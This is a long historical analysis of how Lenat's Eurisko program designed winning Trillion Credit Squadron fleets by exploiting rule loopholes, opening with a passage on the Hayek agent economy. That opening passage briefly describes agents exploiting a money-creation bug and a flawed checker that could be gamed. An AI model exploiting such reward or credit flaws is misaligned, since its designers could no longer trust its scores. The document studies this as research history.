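| Genetic programming, best run | Tried both ways | 70 per cent of 3-block and 30 per cent of 4-block goals |

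In the successful runs with the counting function, a thousand or more agents divided the work. A few removed wrong blocks, most added correct ones, and others declared the job done. Hundreds of agents could act in turn before any reward arrived. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) describes an earlier version of Hayek that could solve Blocks World problems of any size but relied on rewards for partial progress.

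The lottery runs were a control experiment. Each agent's chance of winning was proportional to its bid, as some work on classifier systems had recommended, so an owner could lose the problem to a much lower bidder. Baum and Durdanovic take the poor results as evidence that property rights matter. But a lottery also adds chance to every step, which could ruin long solutions by itself, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. An auction that picked a suitable agent 99 per cent of the time would pick one at all of 200 steps in only about 13 per cent of attempts.

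Their problems with money are more relevant to false credit. When new agents received money from outside the system, or when a bug let agents create it, Hayek soon exploited the extra source and the agents stopped cooperating on the blocks. When taxes took out too much money, the economy collapsed, leaving essentially random agents. Baum and Durdanovic give no figures for these failures, but the first matches Miller and Drexler's prediction about programs that can create value from nothing.

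Hayek did less well on other puzzles. In one set of runs on Rubik's cube, it solved 80 per cent of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40 per cent of those scrambled with 30, but every version stopped improving after a few days. On Rush Hour, a puzzle about moving cars out of a jam, it solved 15 of the 40 problems at least once, but never more than nine in the same run. Correct credit helps a search keep good rules, but the search must first find them. Baum and Durdanovic attribute the plateau on Rubik's cube to the difficulty of finding the next useful piece of code, which had become too long to turn up by chance.

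Hayek also relied on a barrier like Lenat's. Its agents could inspect and move blocks, do arithmetic, test conditions and repeat steps, but their language had no instruction for changing the auction or an agent's wealth, so H59 could not have arisen there. The agents couldn't improve the auction either. Hayek avoided Eurisko's problem partly because its programs had much less freedom to revise the system.

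One version of Hayek was closer to Eurisko because its agents wrote or modified other agents. They earned a share of the profits those new agents later made, so they gained nothing from creating an agent that only looked valuable. After a week, this version performed 30 to 50 per cent better than a control that threw away the new agents and used random mutations instead. But writing agents took so much computing time that this version did no better than the simpler Hayek.

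Such an economy would be harder to build for Eurisko. A set of blocks can have a single owner, but Eurisko's heuristics produced concepts and other heuristics, which many rules could use at once. Baum and Durdanovic considered an economy in which agents buy and sell information, but said they had not worked out how to make one work.

Even a perfect internal economy depends on an accurate external reward. If the program that checked Hayek's blocks had compared only the heights of the stacks, agents that piled up blocks in any order would have earned the full reward and shared it through proper auctions, without stealing or forging money.

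## How did Eurisko arrive at the fleet that won in 1981?

Trillion Credit Squadron (TCS) is a war game in which two players each design a fleet of spaceships on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits, then fight each other. Game Designers' Workshop, a company in Normal, Illinois, published it as part of Traveller. In 1981 the rules filled three books, about 200 pages in total.

Players do most of their work before the battle. Each ship involves about 50 decisions, such as how much armour and fuel it has and which engines, computer and weapons it carries. Many of these decisions affect the others. Thicker armour makes a ship heavier and less agile, and a stronger engine to compensate needs more fuel. The player then combines up to 100 ships into a fleet that meets the entry conditions. The 1981 conditions included a limit of 200 pilots and a cap on technology level, according to the rules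 that players quote in Pete's forum discussion *CT Only*.

In battle, each player divides the fleet into a front line, which exchanges fire with the enemy, and a reserve behind it. Every round, the players choose which ships to put in front and what to shoot at, and dice and tables determine the damage. Players decide little else, and one player in *HG Starships*, a 1995 email discussion by Munn, Clark and colleagues, called this lack of manoeuvre a major weakness because it makes ship design so important. Lenat chose the game partly because design mattered so much. Most battles were tactically trivial, so Eurisko did not need to fight well if it could design a good fleet.

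Lenat entered the tournament at Origins, a games convention held in San Mateo, California, over the 4 July weekend of 1981. In *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense*, Metz describes several hundred players in a banquet hall, with paper pieces on the tables and a knockout bracket on the wall. The winner had to win six rounds. According to Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), this was one of three national TCS tournaments that year, and the three winners never played each other.

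### The fleet that everyone expected

The game's designers had already used a computer to look for the best fleet, with a linear programming model. Linear programming finds the best mix of things to buy when costs and benefits simply add up, so that doubling the quantity of an item doubles both its cost and its benefit. The results convinced the designers that the best fleet had about 20 huge ships.

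Most entrants brought fleets close to the designers' answer. A typical ship had light armour, fairly high agility, many small energy weapons and one spinal mount, a huge gun that could destroy another ship with one shot. Lenat gave Eurisko a similar starting fleet of twenty large, fairly fast ships, each with moderate armour, some small weapons and a spinal mount.

Eurisko could not find a better fleet by trying every possibility. Lenat estimated that each of a ship's 50 parameters had about ten possible values, so a single ship had about 10^50 possible designs. A fleet of 100 different ships had more than 10^4,800 possible combinations. Many of these fleets would be illegal, but far too many legal ones would remain to test them all.

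### Learning from simulated battles

The 146 units that Lenat typed in covered the rules of the game and the limits on design. Two of them represented playing a game and running a simulation, which were new activities for Eurisko. Lenat later added noughts and crosses and Go to make sure the general concepts about games really were general.

He also wrote three heuristics for managing simulations, which checked whether a battle was over, predicted the winner, and caught battles that would otherwise go on forever. They did this partly by comparing the strengths of the two fleets from round to round. Eurisko could name the winner early if one side's lead kept growing, or call the battle a draw if neither side's strength changed much for several rounds.

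Eurisko designed new fleets by changing existing ones. It could alter the number of ships, their size, their weapons and so on, and it used the TCS rules to avoid illegal fleets or discard them before a battle. At first the changes were random. Each battle took between 2 and 30 minutes, and afterwards Eurisko tried to draw a design rule from the result:

1. It looked for the differences between the two fleets.
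2. It wrote several general rules, each of which would have favoured the winning design over the losing one.
3. It checked these rules against the records of earlier battles.
4. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and ran more battles.

In an invented example, 40 ships with an armour rating of 8 beat 30 ships with a rating of 6. The result fits two rules, that more ships are better and that more armour is better. If earlier battles do not show which matters more, Eurisko can set 40 ships with a rating of 6 against 30 with a rating of 8. If the larger fleet wins, the result supports the rule that more ships are better, at least for similar fleets.

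Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Eurisko then kept all the rules involved, lowered their Worth, and tried a very different fleet. Lenat compares this to a local maximum, a design that no small change can improve although better designs exist.

Eurisko drew rules from these battles and used them to guide its later changes, so it relied less on chance. These rules were very specific, and many applied only to the version of TCS used in 1981.

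Johnson puts the total at about 10,000 battles over several weeks, which would take 333 hours even at 2 minutes each. Lenat entered the unit for energy guns a month before the tournament and usually ran Eurisko overnight for about 12 hours. Thirty such nights on one machine come to 360 hours, so Johnson's figure is possible if nearly all the battles were short, or if several machines shared the work, as they did on some nights. Lenat went through the results each morning to remove bad rules and reward good ones, and he later claimed 60 per cent of the credit for the win.

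### How the designs drifted

One of Eurisko's general heuristics steered it towards unusual fleets early on. The heuristic was to take any interesting measurement and study the things with extreme values. Lenat notes that it had led AM to the prime numbers, which have only two divisors. In TCS, it led Eurisko to consider ships with extreme agility, armour or variety of weapons.

The simulated battles then favoured more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour. Each new fleet beat the one before it and a few older ones that Eurisko picked at random. Agility gradually fell as armour increased, and huge numbers of small missile weapons replaced spinal mounts.

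*Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982) helps explain the change of weapons. Doug Housman, who ran TCS tournaments, drafted these proposed rule changes, and Lenat kept the draft in his Stanford files. Housman thought spinal mounts were too expensive because enemy hits weakened them too quickly. Missiles, by contrast, cost nothing, weighed nothing and never ran out.

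Housman also wrote that "rocks" had won tournaments in 1981, rather than the sleek, wedge-shaped ships many players had expected. A rock was a hollowed-out asteroid used as a cheap, sturdy hull. Hobby Pages describes the winning fleets at the other two national tournaments as conventional, so Housman may have been thinking mainly of Origins. The runner-up there also had a heavily armoured fleet, though a less extreme one than Lenat's, so finding this kind of design evidently did not require a computer.

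The winning fleet had 96 ships of six types, which collins355 lists in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*. Lenat named the main type after the program.

| Type | Number | Tons each | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | front line, with thick armour and many small missile batteries |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | armed fuel tanker |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | destroying large ships with a meson gun, which armour does not stop |
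| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | destroying small, agile ships |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | surviving when nothing else can |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | unclear |

The main ships were small compared with their opponents, but each still had a crew of 131 and cost about 13 billion credits. A player who divides the budget equally among 20 ships can spend 50 billion on each. The listed prices of all 96 ships add up to 1.23 trillion credits, which is over the limit of 1 trillion, but they presumably don't include a discount for building ships in quantity. A discount of 20% would bring the total down to 0.98 trillion.

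The fleet had tankers because the entry conditions required some ships that could collect fuel. A player in the discussion by Munn and colleagues could not see why it had them, or why they were so fast and heavily armed. The weapons probably came from another of Eurisko's general heuristics, which was to explore what happens when one thing fills two roles. It led Lenat to consider using warships as tankers.

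More generally, Eurisko learned from its battles to choose a solution that is nearly, but not quite, extreme in almost all TCS design decisions. Lenat calls this the "nearly extreme" heuristic. The final fleet had 96 ships when the rules allowed 100. Its main ships had an agility of 2, just above the minimum, and carried just one of most types of small weapon, rather than none or many.

Lenat does not explain why it helped to stop just short of the extreme. One reason may be that the TCS rules had many thresholds. A reply to collins355 points out that ships of 20,000 tons or more were easier to hit, and both the Cisor and the Queller were just below that size. The first unit of something could also be worth much more than the second. A single laser did little damage to an enemy, but it could absorb a hit that might otherwise have destroyed something useful.

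### The lifeboat and its killer

Eurisko discovered some of its strangest ships by accident. In one simulated battle, an otherwise awful fleet included a tiny, very agile ship. The enemy destroyed everything else but could not hit this "lifeboat", however many rounds it fired.

Some ships in TCS were impossible to hit. An attacker rolls two dice and has to reach a certain number after adjustments, including one for the target's agility. If a gun needs a 7 and the target's agility takes 6 off the roll, the attacker has to roll 13, but two dice cannot make more than 12. Housman listed such ships among the game's problems and proposed that an unadjusted roll of 12 should always hit a fighter.

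The lifeboat could not win the battle, but it prevented a complete defeat. Once it was the only ship left on its side, neither fleet's strength would have changed much, so Eurisko's heuristics for ending a simulation could have ended the battle in a draw. Eurisko generalized this lucky result into a design rule that every fleet should include one such ship.

An opponent could do the same, so a very general heuristic led Eurisko to look for a ship that could destroy lifeboats. The ship it eventually found had no armour, the slowest possible engines, the largest possible computer for aiming, and one enormous particle accelerator. Players usually ignored this weapon because its broad beam glanced off heavy armour, but it was very easy to aim. Any normally armed ship would quickly have destroyed this ship. It was useful only against an enemy with lifeboats, so Eurisko would probably have rejected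 it if every simulated opponent had been a conventional fleet.

The published fleet does not quite match Lenat's description of these ships. He mentions one unhittable ship and a couple of ships for killing others like it, but the published list has seven Wasps and three Quellers. He also describes the unhittable ship as unarmoured and purely defensive, yet the Wasp's design code includes a missile weapon and the same armour rating as the main ships. The Queller has some armour too. Either the designs changed after Eurisko first found them, or Lenat simplified them in his account.

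### Twenty ships against ninety-six

Lenat describes a typical tournament battle between Eurisko's 96 ships and a conventional fleet of 20. In the first exchange of fire, Eurisko lost about 15 ships and the enemy about 5, but that was only 16 per cent of Eurisko's fleet and 25 per cent of the enemy's.

Most enemy ships sank one of Eurisko's ships each, as one would expect from a fleet that relied on spinal mounts, which destroy one ship per shot. Such losses do less damage to a fleet of many cheap ships than to a fleet of a few expensive ones. The enemy's smaller energy weapons could do little against heavy armour. Each enemy ship that sank left one fewer spinal mount firing, so Eurisko lost fewer ships in the next exchange.

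A simple attrition model illustrates how this advantage grows. It takes two rates from Lenat's figures for the first exchange and assumes that they never change. Each enemy ship sinks 15/20, or 0.75, of a Eurisko ship per exchange. Each Eurisko ship sinks 5/96, or about 0.052, of an enemy ship. Both sides fire at once, so the losses depend on the numbers before the exchange:

- enemy ships left = enemy ships − 0.052 × Eurisko's ships
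- Eurisko's ships left = Eurisko's ships − 0.75 × enemy ships

| Exchanges of fire | Enemy and Eurisko, Lenat's figures | Enemy and Eurisko, model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 and 96 | 20 and 96 |
| 1 | 15 and 81 | 15 and 81 |
| 2 | 11 and 70 | 10.8 and 69.8 |
| 3 | not given | 7.1 and 61.7 |
| 4 | 1 and 46 | 3.9 and 56.3 |
| 5 | 0 and not given | 1.0 and 53.4 |

The model must match the first exchange, because its rates come from there, but it also predicts the second almost exactly. After that, it underestimates how quickly both sides lose ships. By the fourth exchange, Lenat's opponent has 1 ship left and Eurisko has 46, while the model predicts 4 and 56.

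Eurisko's losses in the third and fourth exchanges are surprisingly high. It lost 24 ships to an enemy that had only 11 at the start of the third exchange. Even if all 11 had survived to fire in both exchanges and had each sunk a ship each time, Eurisko would have lost only 22. The model may predict too few losses because it treats every ship as either undamaged or sunk. In TCS, damage adds up over several rounds, so ships hit early in a battle could sink later. Lenat's figures may also be rough.

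His total of 96 also includes 21 special ships, which he says did not need to enter the front line in such a battle. If those stay safe in reserve and only the 75 main ships fire, the model predicts that about 5 enemy ships and 56 of Eurisko's would remain after four exchanges, which fits no better.

In models like this, a fleet's strength grows with the square of its numbers, because a fleet with twice as many ships does twice as much damage and takes twice as long to destroy. Pete uses this rule, called Lanchester's law, to explain Eurisko's success. With the rates above, one enemy ship sinks 14.4 times as many ships per exchange as one of Eurisko's. But Eurisko has 4.8 times as many ships, and 4.8 squared is about 23, which is more than 14.4, so Eurisko wins. It would need about 76 ships of the same type to break even.

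The square law may also explain why the designers' model favoured 20 huge ships. A linear model based on how many ships a fleet could sink in one exchange would have rated the conventional fleet three times as highly as Eurisko's. Lenat does not say what the designers' model measured, so this is a guess. But a model that only adds up the value of each ship cannot capture an advantage that grows with the square of the number of ships.

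### Resignations and the final

Lenat had never played or watched a game of TCS before the tournament, and he had no practice rounds. Experienced players jeered at his fleet because it had so few large weapons.

His first match followed the pattern above. Johnson reports that the opponent sank 50 of Eurisko's ships in four rounds of fire but lost 19 of its own 20. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot. The next few resigned during the first or second round of combat. Most tournament matches took two to four hours, but most of Lenat's took only a few minutes. Because the later opponents resigned so early, Lenat's figures for the third and fourth exchanges can come only from the first match or from simulations.

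In the final, Lenat faced a fleet more like his own, with heavy armour, low agility and few large weapons. A battle between two such fleets could have lasted a very long time. Housman mentions TCS games that ran for more than 400 turns without a result, which he blames on the endless supply of missiles.

Lenat's opponent had no lifeboats and nothing that could destroy one. Lenat pointed out that if he began to lose, he could leave a lifeboat in the front line, withdraw his other ships, repair them and start the battle again. He could repeat this until he was winning, and then fight to the end. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered without a fight.

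Pete thinks the referee should ideally have disallowed this tactic and made the two fleets fight, although Lenat might still have won. Eurisko's main ships won the tournament without fighting another heavily armoured fleet outside the simulations.

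## Which gaps in the rules did the fleets use, and did new rules close them?

Lenat thought that little of what Eurisko learned from TCS would apply to real ships. He describes its discoveries as loopholes and lucky interactions between rules that the game's designers had not foreseen. A rulebook of about 100 pages can't describe a war completely, and he expected the gaps to help him.

Housman's draft rule changes, in a file dated 4 February 1982, give the organisers' side. The file contains 15 numbered proposals, with comments by two readers who signed as BE and THS. Housman attributes several of the tricks to players in general, so Eurisko was not alone in finding them.

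### Two spare crew members

Traveller players write a ship's design as a code, in which one digit stands for crew size. The digit goes up by one each time the crew grows tenfold, so ships with 100 and 900 people have the same digit. A hit on the crew lowered the digit by one, which saved players from counting casualties. As Lenat describes it, the crew fell to the next power of ten below its current size, for example from 370 to 100 or from 82 to 10.

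Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 people on them. The first crew hit would have cut a crew of 99 to 10, but it cut a crew of 101 to 100, which was still enough to run the ship. A hit on a crew of 100 also left 10, so one spare person would not have been enough, and the trick protected each ship only once.

No ship in the 1981 fleet listing that collins355 posted has a crew of 101. The main type has a crew of 131 and 35 marines. If the 131 includes the marines, 96 people run the ship, and the 100 left after one crew hit could do their jobs. But Traveller listings seem to count marines separately. Traveller Wiki's *Errata High Guard*, a collection of corrections to the rulebook for large ships, lists a cruiser with 45 crew and 34 marines, and the non-marine jobs add up to 45. If the 131 also excludes marines, the main type would be 31 people short after one crew hit.

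The other types don't fit either. Three have crews of either at least 170 or at most 19, and a fourth has a crew of 2. The listing has a question mark for the Cisor's crew, but that ship is nearly twice the size of the main type, so 99 people would probably not be enough to run it. Lenat mentions the trick just after he describes the 1982 fleet, so it may come from that fleet or from a design he never entered.

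None of Housman's proposals deals with crew hits. A fix appeared later in an article in the game's magazine and became an official rule. According to Traveller Wiki, players now divide the crew into equal sections, one for each 1,000 tons of ship, and lose whole sections when the crew is hit. A ship of 11,100 tons has 12 sections, so a hit that removes one section from a crew of 101 kills about eight people. The ship can keep firing until it has lost more than half its crew, so two spare people make almost no difference to how long it can fire.

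### A laser to absorb damage

Ships in TCS fired their weapons in groups called batteries. A hit on a ship's weapons normally destroyed one battery, but if the ship had only one battery of that type left, the hit just weakened it, presumably to represent a gun that was damaged but still working. Hans Rancke-Madsen, one of the players in the discussion by Munn and colleagues, adds that the defender chose which weapon took the hit. He suspected that the feeble extra weapons in Lenat's fleet served as armour.

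Lenat confirms this, saying that most of his ships had a single laser among about 50 batteries and that its only purpose was to absorb damage. The listing matches his account of the laser. Besides its missiles, the main type has one laser battery of strength 3 and one energy-weapon battery of strength 4. If each hit removes one point of strength, these two batteries absorb seven hits before the ship loses any missiles. The total number of batteries is less clear, because the listing records the missile batteries as V, which usually stands for 29 in Traveller and would give the ship 32 batteries in all rather than about 50.

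Housman complained that designers were buying single batteries to absorb hits rather than to fight. He proposed that one hit destroy any battery mounted in turrets, so the two spare batteries would have absorbed two hits instead of seven. But he exempted ships under 500 tons, so a player could have kept using the trick by building ships of 499 tons. The old rule for a ship's last battery is still in Traveller Wiki's corrections, so this gap apparently stayed open in the official game.

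### Ships that could not be hit

Agility in TCS represents how well a ship can dodge. Eurisko's lifeboat showed that a small, agile ship could raise the number an attacker needed above what two dice can roll. Housman objected that a player had to aim a spinal mount at a mere fighter to kill it.

His remedy was that an unadjusted roll of 12 should always hit a fighter. This gives each shot only a 1 in 36 chance, but a fleet with many small batteries could fire many shots. A hundred shots would have a 94 per cent chance of at least one hit, although the hit would still have to get through any armour.

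The proposal might not have applied to the lifeboats in Lenat's fleet. These seven Wasps weighed 1,000 tons each, and Traveller Wiki classes fighters as small craft, which are under 100 tons. But the fleet listing calls the Wasp a fighter, so a referee could have ruled either way. BE suggested a version that did not depend on the word "fighter". Any attacker who rolled 12 would roll again and add 6. About one shot in 62 would then hit a ship that could be hit only on a 13, whatever the ship's size.

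Another gap was emergency agility, a related rule that let a ship divert power from its weapons to dodging. Missiles needed no power, so small missile ships could dodge at full strength and still fire, and players used emergency agility all the time. Housman proposed that these ships lose computer help with aiming and subtract 2 from their rolls. The official correction went further and banned ships using emergency agility from firing anything except sandcasters, which are defensive. Lenat does not mention this trick, though it would have suited the Wasp, whose only weapon was a battery of missiles.

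### Repairs, missiles and battles without end

Crews could repair their ships during a battle, and ships in reserve were safe as long as something held the front line. Both rules reflect what real fleets do. In the 1981 final, these rules and a ship that could not be hit allowed Lenat to threaten to withdraw whenever he was losing, repair his whole fleet and start again. Housman thought the repair rules were complicated and made repairs unrealistically fast, and he proposed dropping them from tournaments.

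Repairs could also prevent either side from winning. In a discussion that included Pete, another player calculated that if two fleets of Eurisko's main ships fought each other, each side would be repairing damage as fast as the other inflicted it after about 65 rounds. The endless games Housman complained of ran to as many as 550 rounds.

He considered missiles the biggest problem in TCS. A triple missile turret weighed one ton, fired three missiles a turn and never ran out. The rules mentioned magazines for storing missiles but did not explain how they worked. Housman gives the weight of a missile as 50 kilograms, so a turret that fired for 550 turns would use 1,650 missiles weighing 82.5 tonnes in total.

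Under his proposal, a turret would hold enough missiles for ten turns, and a ship would need a ton of magazine space for every 30 extra missiles. The main ships in Lenat's fleet had 8 tons of cargo space, enough for 240 missiles. If each had at least 29 triple turrets, it would fire 87 or more missiles a turn and run out by its thirteenth turn. The limit would have made little difference in most of Lenat's battles, which by his account lasted about five exchanges of fire or ended earlier when the opponent resigned. It would have mattered against another heavily armoured fleet, as in the final.

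Some games had the opposite problem and got through only three rounds in five hours. Housman suggested a limit of 15 minutes per player per turn, and a way to score unfinished battles. Each side would add the value of the ships it had lost to the damage on those that remained, then divide the total by what the fleet had cost. The side with the lower percentage would win. A player who was behind could no longer avoid defeat just by keeping one lifeboat alive.

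### Fuel tanks left behind

To enter the 1981 Traveller tournament, a fleet had to be able to make a faster-than-light jump of distance 3. The fuel for such a jump takes up 30 per cent of a ship. Traveller also has drop tanks, which are external fuel tanks that a ship discards when they are empty.

Lenat's main ships carried all their jump fuel in drop tanks. Each ship weighed 11,100 tons and held only 555 tons of fuel inside, for its power plant. This left 3,330 tons free for armour, engines and weapons. The ships could reach the battle, as the entry condition required, but could not leave afterwards.

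Players still disagree about whether this was fair. One in Pete's discussion thinks the organisers should have disqualified the fleet because it met the jump requirement only technically. Another replies that the fleet had to be able to reach the battle, not get home. In the discussion by Munn and colleagues, Kenneth Hagler points out that in a longer campaign an enemy could shoot off the tanks, retreat, and wait 30 days for the fleet to run out of power. No opponent could do that in a tournament, where each battle was separate and the organisers restored every fleet to its original state for the next round.

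Housman wanted fleets to include tugs that could move drop tanks, but he did not propose banning the tanks. According to BE's notes, he thought a ship should be able to make at least a short jump with its tanks attached.

### Which changes took effect

Housman's draft is good evidence of what bothered the organisers, but not of what the 1982 rules were. He had tested his proposals in consolation rounds, games for players already knocked out, and reported that players liked them and designed more varied ships. He planned to keep the changes in those rounds during 1982 and to use them in the main tournaments only if they became official.

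| Gap | Housman's proposal | What is known to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| A crew hit leaves a power of ten | none | official rules later divided crews into sections |
| A ship's last battery weakens gradually | one hit destroys a turret battery, except on ships under 500 tons | official rules kept the gradual loss |
| Some ships are impossible to hit | a roll of 12 always hits a fighter | not known |
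| Missile ships use emergency agility all the time | worse aim | official rules later banned nearly all firing |
| Ships repair themselves behind a screen | no repairs in tournaments | tournament organisers adopted this after 1981 |
| Missiles weigh nothing and never run out | limited ammunition | not known |
| Battles have no result | time limits and a score for damage | not known |
| Ships carry their jump fuel in drop tanks | tugs to move the tanks | Lenat expected a ban in 1983 |

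Lenat confirms the ban on repairs and says it made the unhittable ship almost useless. A lifeboat could still survive, but the ships behind it could no longer recover. He also reports that the new rules made large weapons much cheaper. Housman had complained about their cost, but in his draft he proposed only that they last longer under fire.

The ban on drop tanks has some support in *What is a Safari Ship?*, where a player writes that tournaments banned them because of Eurisko, though the ban is not in the TCS book.

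### The 1982 fleet

Lenat won again in July 1982, at the University of Maryland in Baltimore, after six more knockout rounds. Most of his ships were very fast and had no armour, whereas the main ships of 1981 had been slow and heavily armoured. The fleet still had no large weapons, even at their new price, and experienced players jeered at it as they had the year before.

Eurisko also designed a ship with practically no defence, which had a key role in the fleet. Lenat writes that these ships decided the final because the opponent resigned on seeing them, without firing a shot. He does not explain why they were so threatening.

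Neither Pete nor Hobby Pages could find a listing of the 1982 fleet, so nobody can check its designs as they can for 1981. Pete speculates that the ships carried many lasers and relied on agility to keep the battle at short range, where lasers work best. Another possible reason for leaving out armour is that two of Housman's proposals would have weakened it. One gave lucky shots a second chance to get through, and the other let hits from major weapons wear it away. Nobody reports whether either applied in the 1982 tournament.

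Lenat says that the new rules removed most of the unusual features of his first fleet but opened up different loopholes, which he does not list. Housman's draft shows how a rule change could create one. Housman wanted fast ships to be able to slip behind the enemy's reserve and take up a position between two ships, where only those two could fire at them. Before anyone had used this loophole, BE pointed out that a huge warship could hide between two fighters, where almost nothing could hurt it.

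Many of Eurisko's best designs and specific design rules were now illegal or useless, but Lenat reports that most of its general heuristics about the game still worked. His example is the "nearly extreme" heuristic, which was to stop just short of an extreme in almost every design decision. It matched the 1981 ships that had close to the minimum agility, and in 1982 it quickly led Eurisko to the ship with almost no defence.

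The heuristic could still apply after the rules changed because it does not specify which extreme to choose. If only the second-lowest and second-highest options are worth considering for each of a ship's 50 design decisions, the number of designs to consider falls from 10^50 to 2^50, or about 10^15. This is still far too many to test one by one, but simulated battles could guide the rest of the search.

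Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament. In the first year, he said, a week would not have been long enough for Eurisko to settle on a winning fleet. His comparison suggests that the general heuristics saved a lot of time, but in 1982 he also had the simulator and the 146 units from the year before, and Housman's draft may have given him five months' notice of some likely changes. He did not report a run on the 1982 rules without the old heuristics, so nobody can tell how much they contributed.

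### Did Eurisko sink its own ships?

According to a well-known story about the 1982 tournament, Eurisko's ships sank themselves when they were damaged. The story goes back at least to Malcolm Gladwell's 2009 *New Yorker* article, "How David Beats Goliath". In *Traveller in the New Yorker*, Garnfellow told other Traveller players about the article the week it appeared.

Gladwell, quoted in the gaming discussion *Rules and Game Conventions*, writes that the new rules made a fleet's agility one of the criteria for success in battle. He quotes Lenat as saying that any damaged ship in Eurisko's fleet would sink itself, which raised the fleet's agility again. The story has since changed, and one player in the later discussion with Pete says Lenat shot his own slowest ship.

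The tactic makes sense if a fleet is only as agile as its least agile ship. Suppose every ship in a fleet has an agility of 6. A hit on one ship's power plant lowers that ship's agility to 5, so the fleet's agility also falls to 5. If the damaged ship sinks, the fleet's agility returns to 6. A more agile fleet had a better chance of choosing the range of the battle, which could be worth more than one damaged ship.

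A player in Pete's discussion objects that the published rules did not let players scuttle ships, and concludes that the tournament must have had extra rules or a referee's ruling. Housman's draft contains a similar rule, which would have let players abandon ships damaged in combat. BE noted that only ships in the fighting lines would count towards a fleet's agility. A player could therefore have raised the fleet's agility by abandoning a slow ship.

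The draft also proposed that when players scored a battle by the value of their losses, an abandoned ship would count at its full original cost, however slight the damage. The tactic would then have been worthwhile only if the extra agility was worth more than the ship. It's not known whether the proposal applied in the 1982 tournament.

The main evidence for the story is Lenat's own statement. He was there, but he made the statement about 27 years later, and the accounts from the 1980s don't include the story. Lenat's 1983 paper gives the crew trick and the lone laser as examples of what Eurisko found but does not mention ships sinking themselves. The story is also missing from Johnson's article, based on an interview two years after the tournament, and from the short account in Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) that Munn quotes.

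Lenat's account of the 1981 fleet in the same article is also unreliable. Gladwell quotes him as saying that its ships had powerful weapons and no defence, and sank after one hit. The published listing shows thick armour and many small weapons, and the usual complaint about the fleet at the tournament was that it lacked big guns. Koster's *How David Beats Goliath* quotes another passage from Gladwell about sending a thousand defenceless ships into battle, but the real fleet had 96. Ships without armour fit the 1982 fleet better, so Lenat or Gladwell may have mixed up the two years.

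The story of the self-sinking ships is therefore plausible but poorly supported. Lenat may have been remembering a real tactic based on abandoning ships, or one that Eurisko found in simulation and never used in the tournament. The loopholes described in his 1983 paper are better examples of what Eurisko did, because he wrote about them soon after the event and other sources confirm parts of his account.

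### Why Lenat stopped competing

In the 1983 paper, Lenat still expected to enter a third time. He wrote that the July 1983 rules would get rid of drop tanks, that this and other changes would force a complete redesign, and that he looked forward to the challenge. He suggested that the first time Eurisko failed to win might be the sign that it had "arrived". He thought Eurisko had benefited from its lack of common sense, which left it with few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like.

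In 1984, Lenat told Johnson a different ending to the story. He said the organisers were very unhappy about his second win and asked him not to compete again. They told him they would stop holding the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983. He did not want that, so he withdrew.

The two accounts are compatible if the organisers made their request after Lenat had finished the paper. Drexler's book and Hobby Pages also report the request, but both may have got it from him, directly or indirectly. No statement by the organisers is known, so it is unclear whether they made a firm threat or an exasperated remark.

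The organisers could fix a loophole only after somebody had noticed it, and two rounds of new rules would not have guaranteed that Eurisko could find no more. In the discussion by Munn and colleagues, Derek Wildstar suggests that players could have responded themselves by studying Eurisko's winning designs, then building fleets to beat them or using the same loopholes. He also wonders whether the organisers would have barred a human designer who had won two years in a row.

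## How much did the program do, and how good is the evidence?

Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40 per cent, and he thought that neither could have won alone. But by his account, Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and design rules, by which he means the loopholes. It also recognised the importance of most of them, and Lenat recognised the importance of the rest. He also caught some faulty design rules that Eurisko would have spent a lot of time on before correcting them.

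### What Lenat did himself

Before the first battle, Lenat typed in the 146 units, wrote three heuristics for managing simulations and supplied a starting fleet. He set Eurisko to work on games by pointing to that topic on the screen. About every 12 hours of machine time, he deleted heuristics he judged invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. At the tournament, he commanded the fleet and made the threat that won the final.

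Lenat's morning reviews make it hard to check how much of the credit belongs to him and how much to Eurisko. When he rewarded a heuristic, he presumably raised its Worth, so Eurisko would have spent more time on it the next night. Even if Eurisko produced every unusual design, Lenat's preferences could have influenced which kinds of design it tried.

Lenat's wording about Eurisko's role also varies from paper to paper. *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982) credits the fleet's oddities to Eurisko "working with the author". The main 1983 paper has almost the same sentence without those words. His other 1983 paper, *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, says that one of Eurisko's heuristics "caused us to consider" using warships as fuel tankers, which suggests that people considered the idea after the program prompted them.

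Eurisko's own records could largely settle how much the program did, because each design rule should have had a MyCreator slot naming its creator. Lenat prints this slot for EnergyGun, but not for any rule about fleets.

People were just as involved in Eurisko's other projects. In number theory, Eurisko found a valid but slow way to factor numbers, and Lenat replaced it with a fast one. In chip design, Eurisko first combined small regions of treated silicon, but James Gibbons, a Stanford professor advising the project, decided that this was too low a level. The team switched to designing paths for current, and Eurisko soon produced a compact device that computes two logical functions at once.

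One of Eurisko's finds in Lisp programming could be confirmed by timing the code, whereas someone had to judge whether a new design rule or mathematical concept was any good. Lisp has a fast test, EQ, for whether two things are the same object, and a slower one, EQUAL, for whether they have the same contents. One of Eurisko's heuristics suggested running EQ first to speed up EQUAL. To Lenat's surprise, it worked. A bug in Interlisp-D, the version of Lisp he was using, made EQUAL needlessly slow when the two objects were identical. Programmers fixed the bug immediately.

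### Do 10,000 battles fit the machine time?

Johnson's figure of 10,000 simulated battles would indicate how much Eurisko did on its own, but Lenat's papers give computing times rather than a total number of battles to compare it with. The 1982 paper gives roughly 500 hours for the first fleet. The main 1983 paper gives 1,300 hours, which probably covers both years, because Lenat submitted it in August 1982, a month after the second tournament.

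Lenat says that each battle took between 2 and 30 minutes. If Eurisko had spent all its time on battles, it could have run this many:

| Average length of a battle | Battles in 500 hours | Battles in 1,300 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 15,000 | 39,000 |
| 3 minutes | 10,000 | 26,000 |
| 7.8 minutes | 3,846 | 10,000 |
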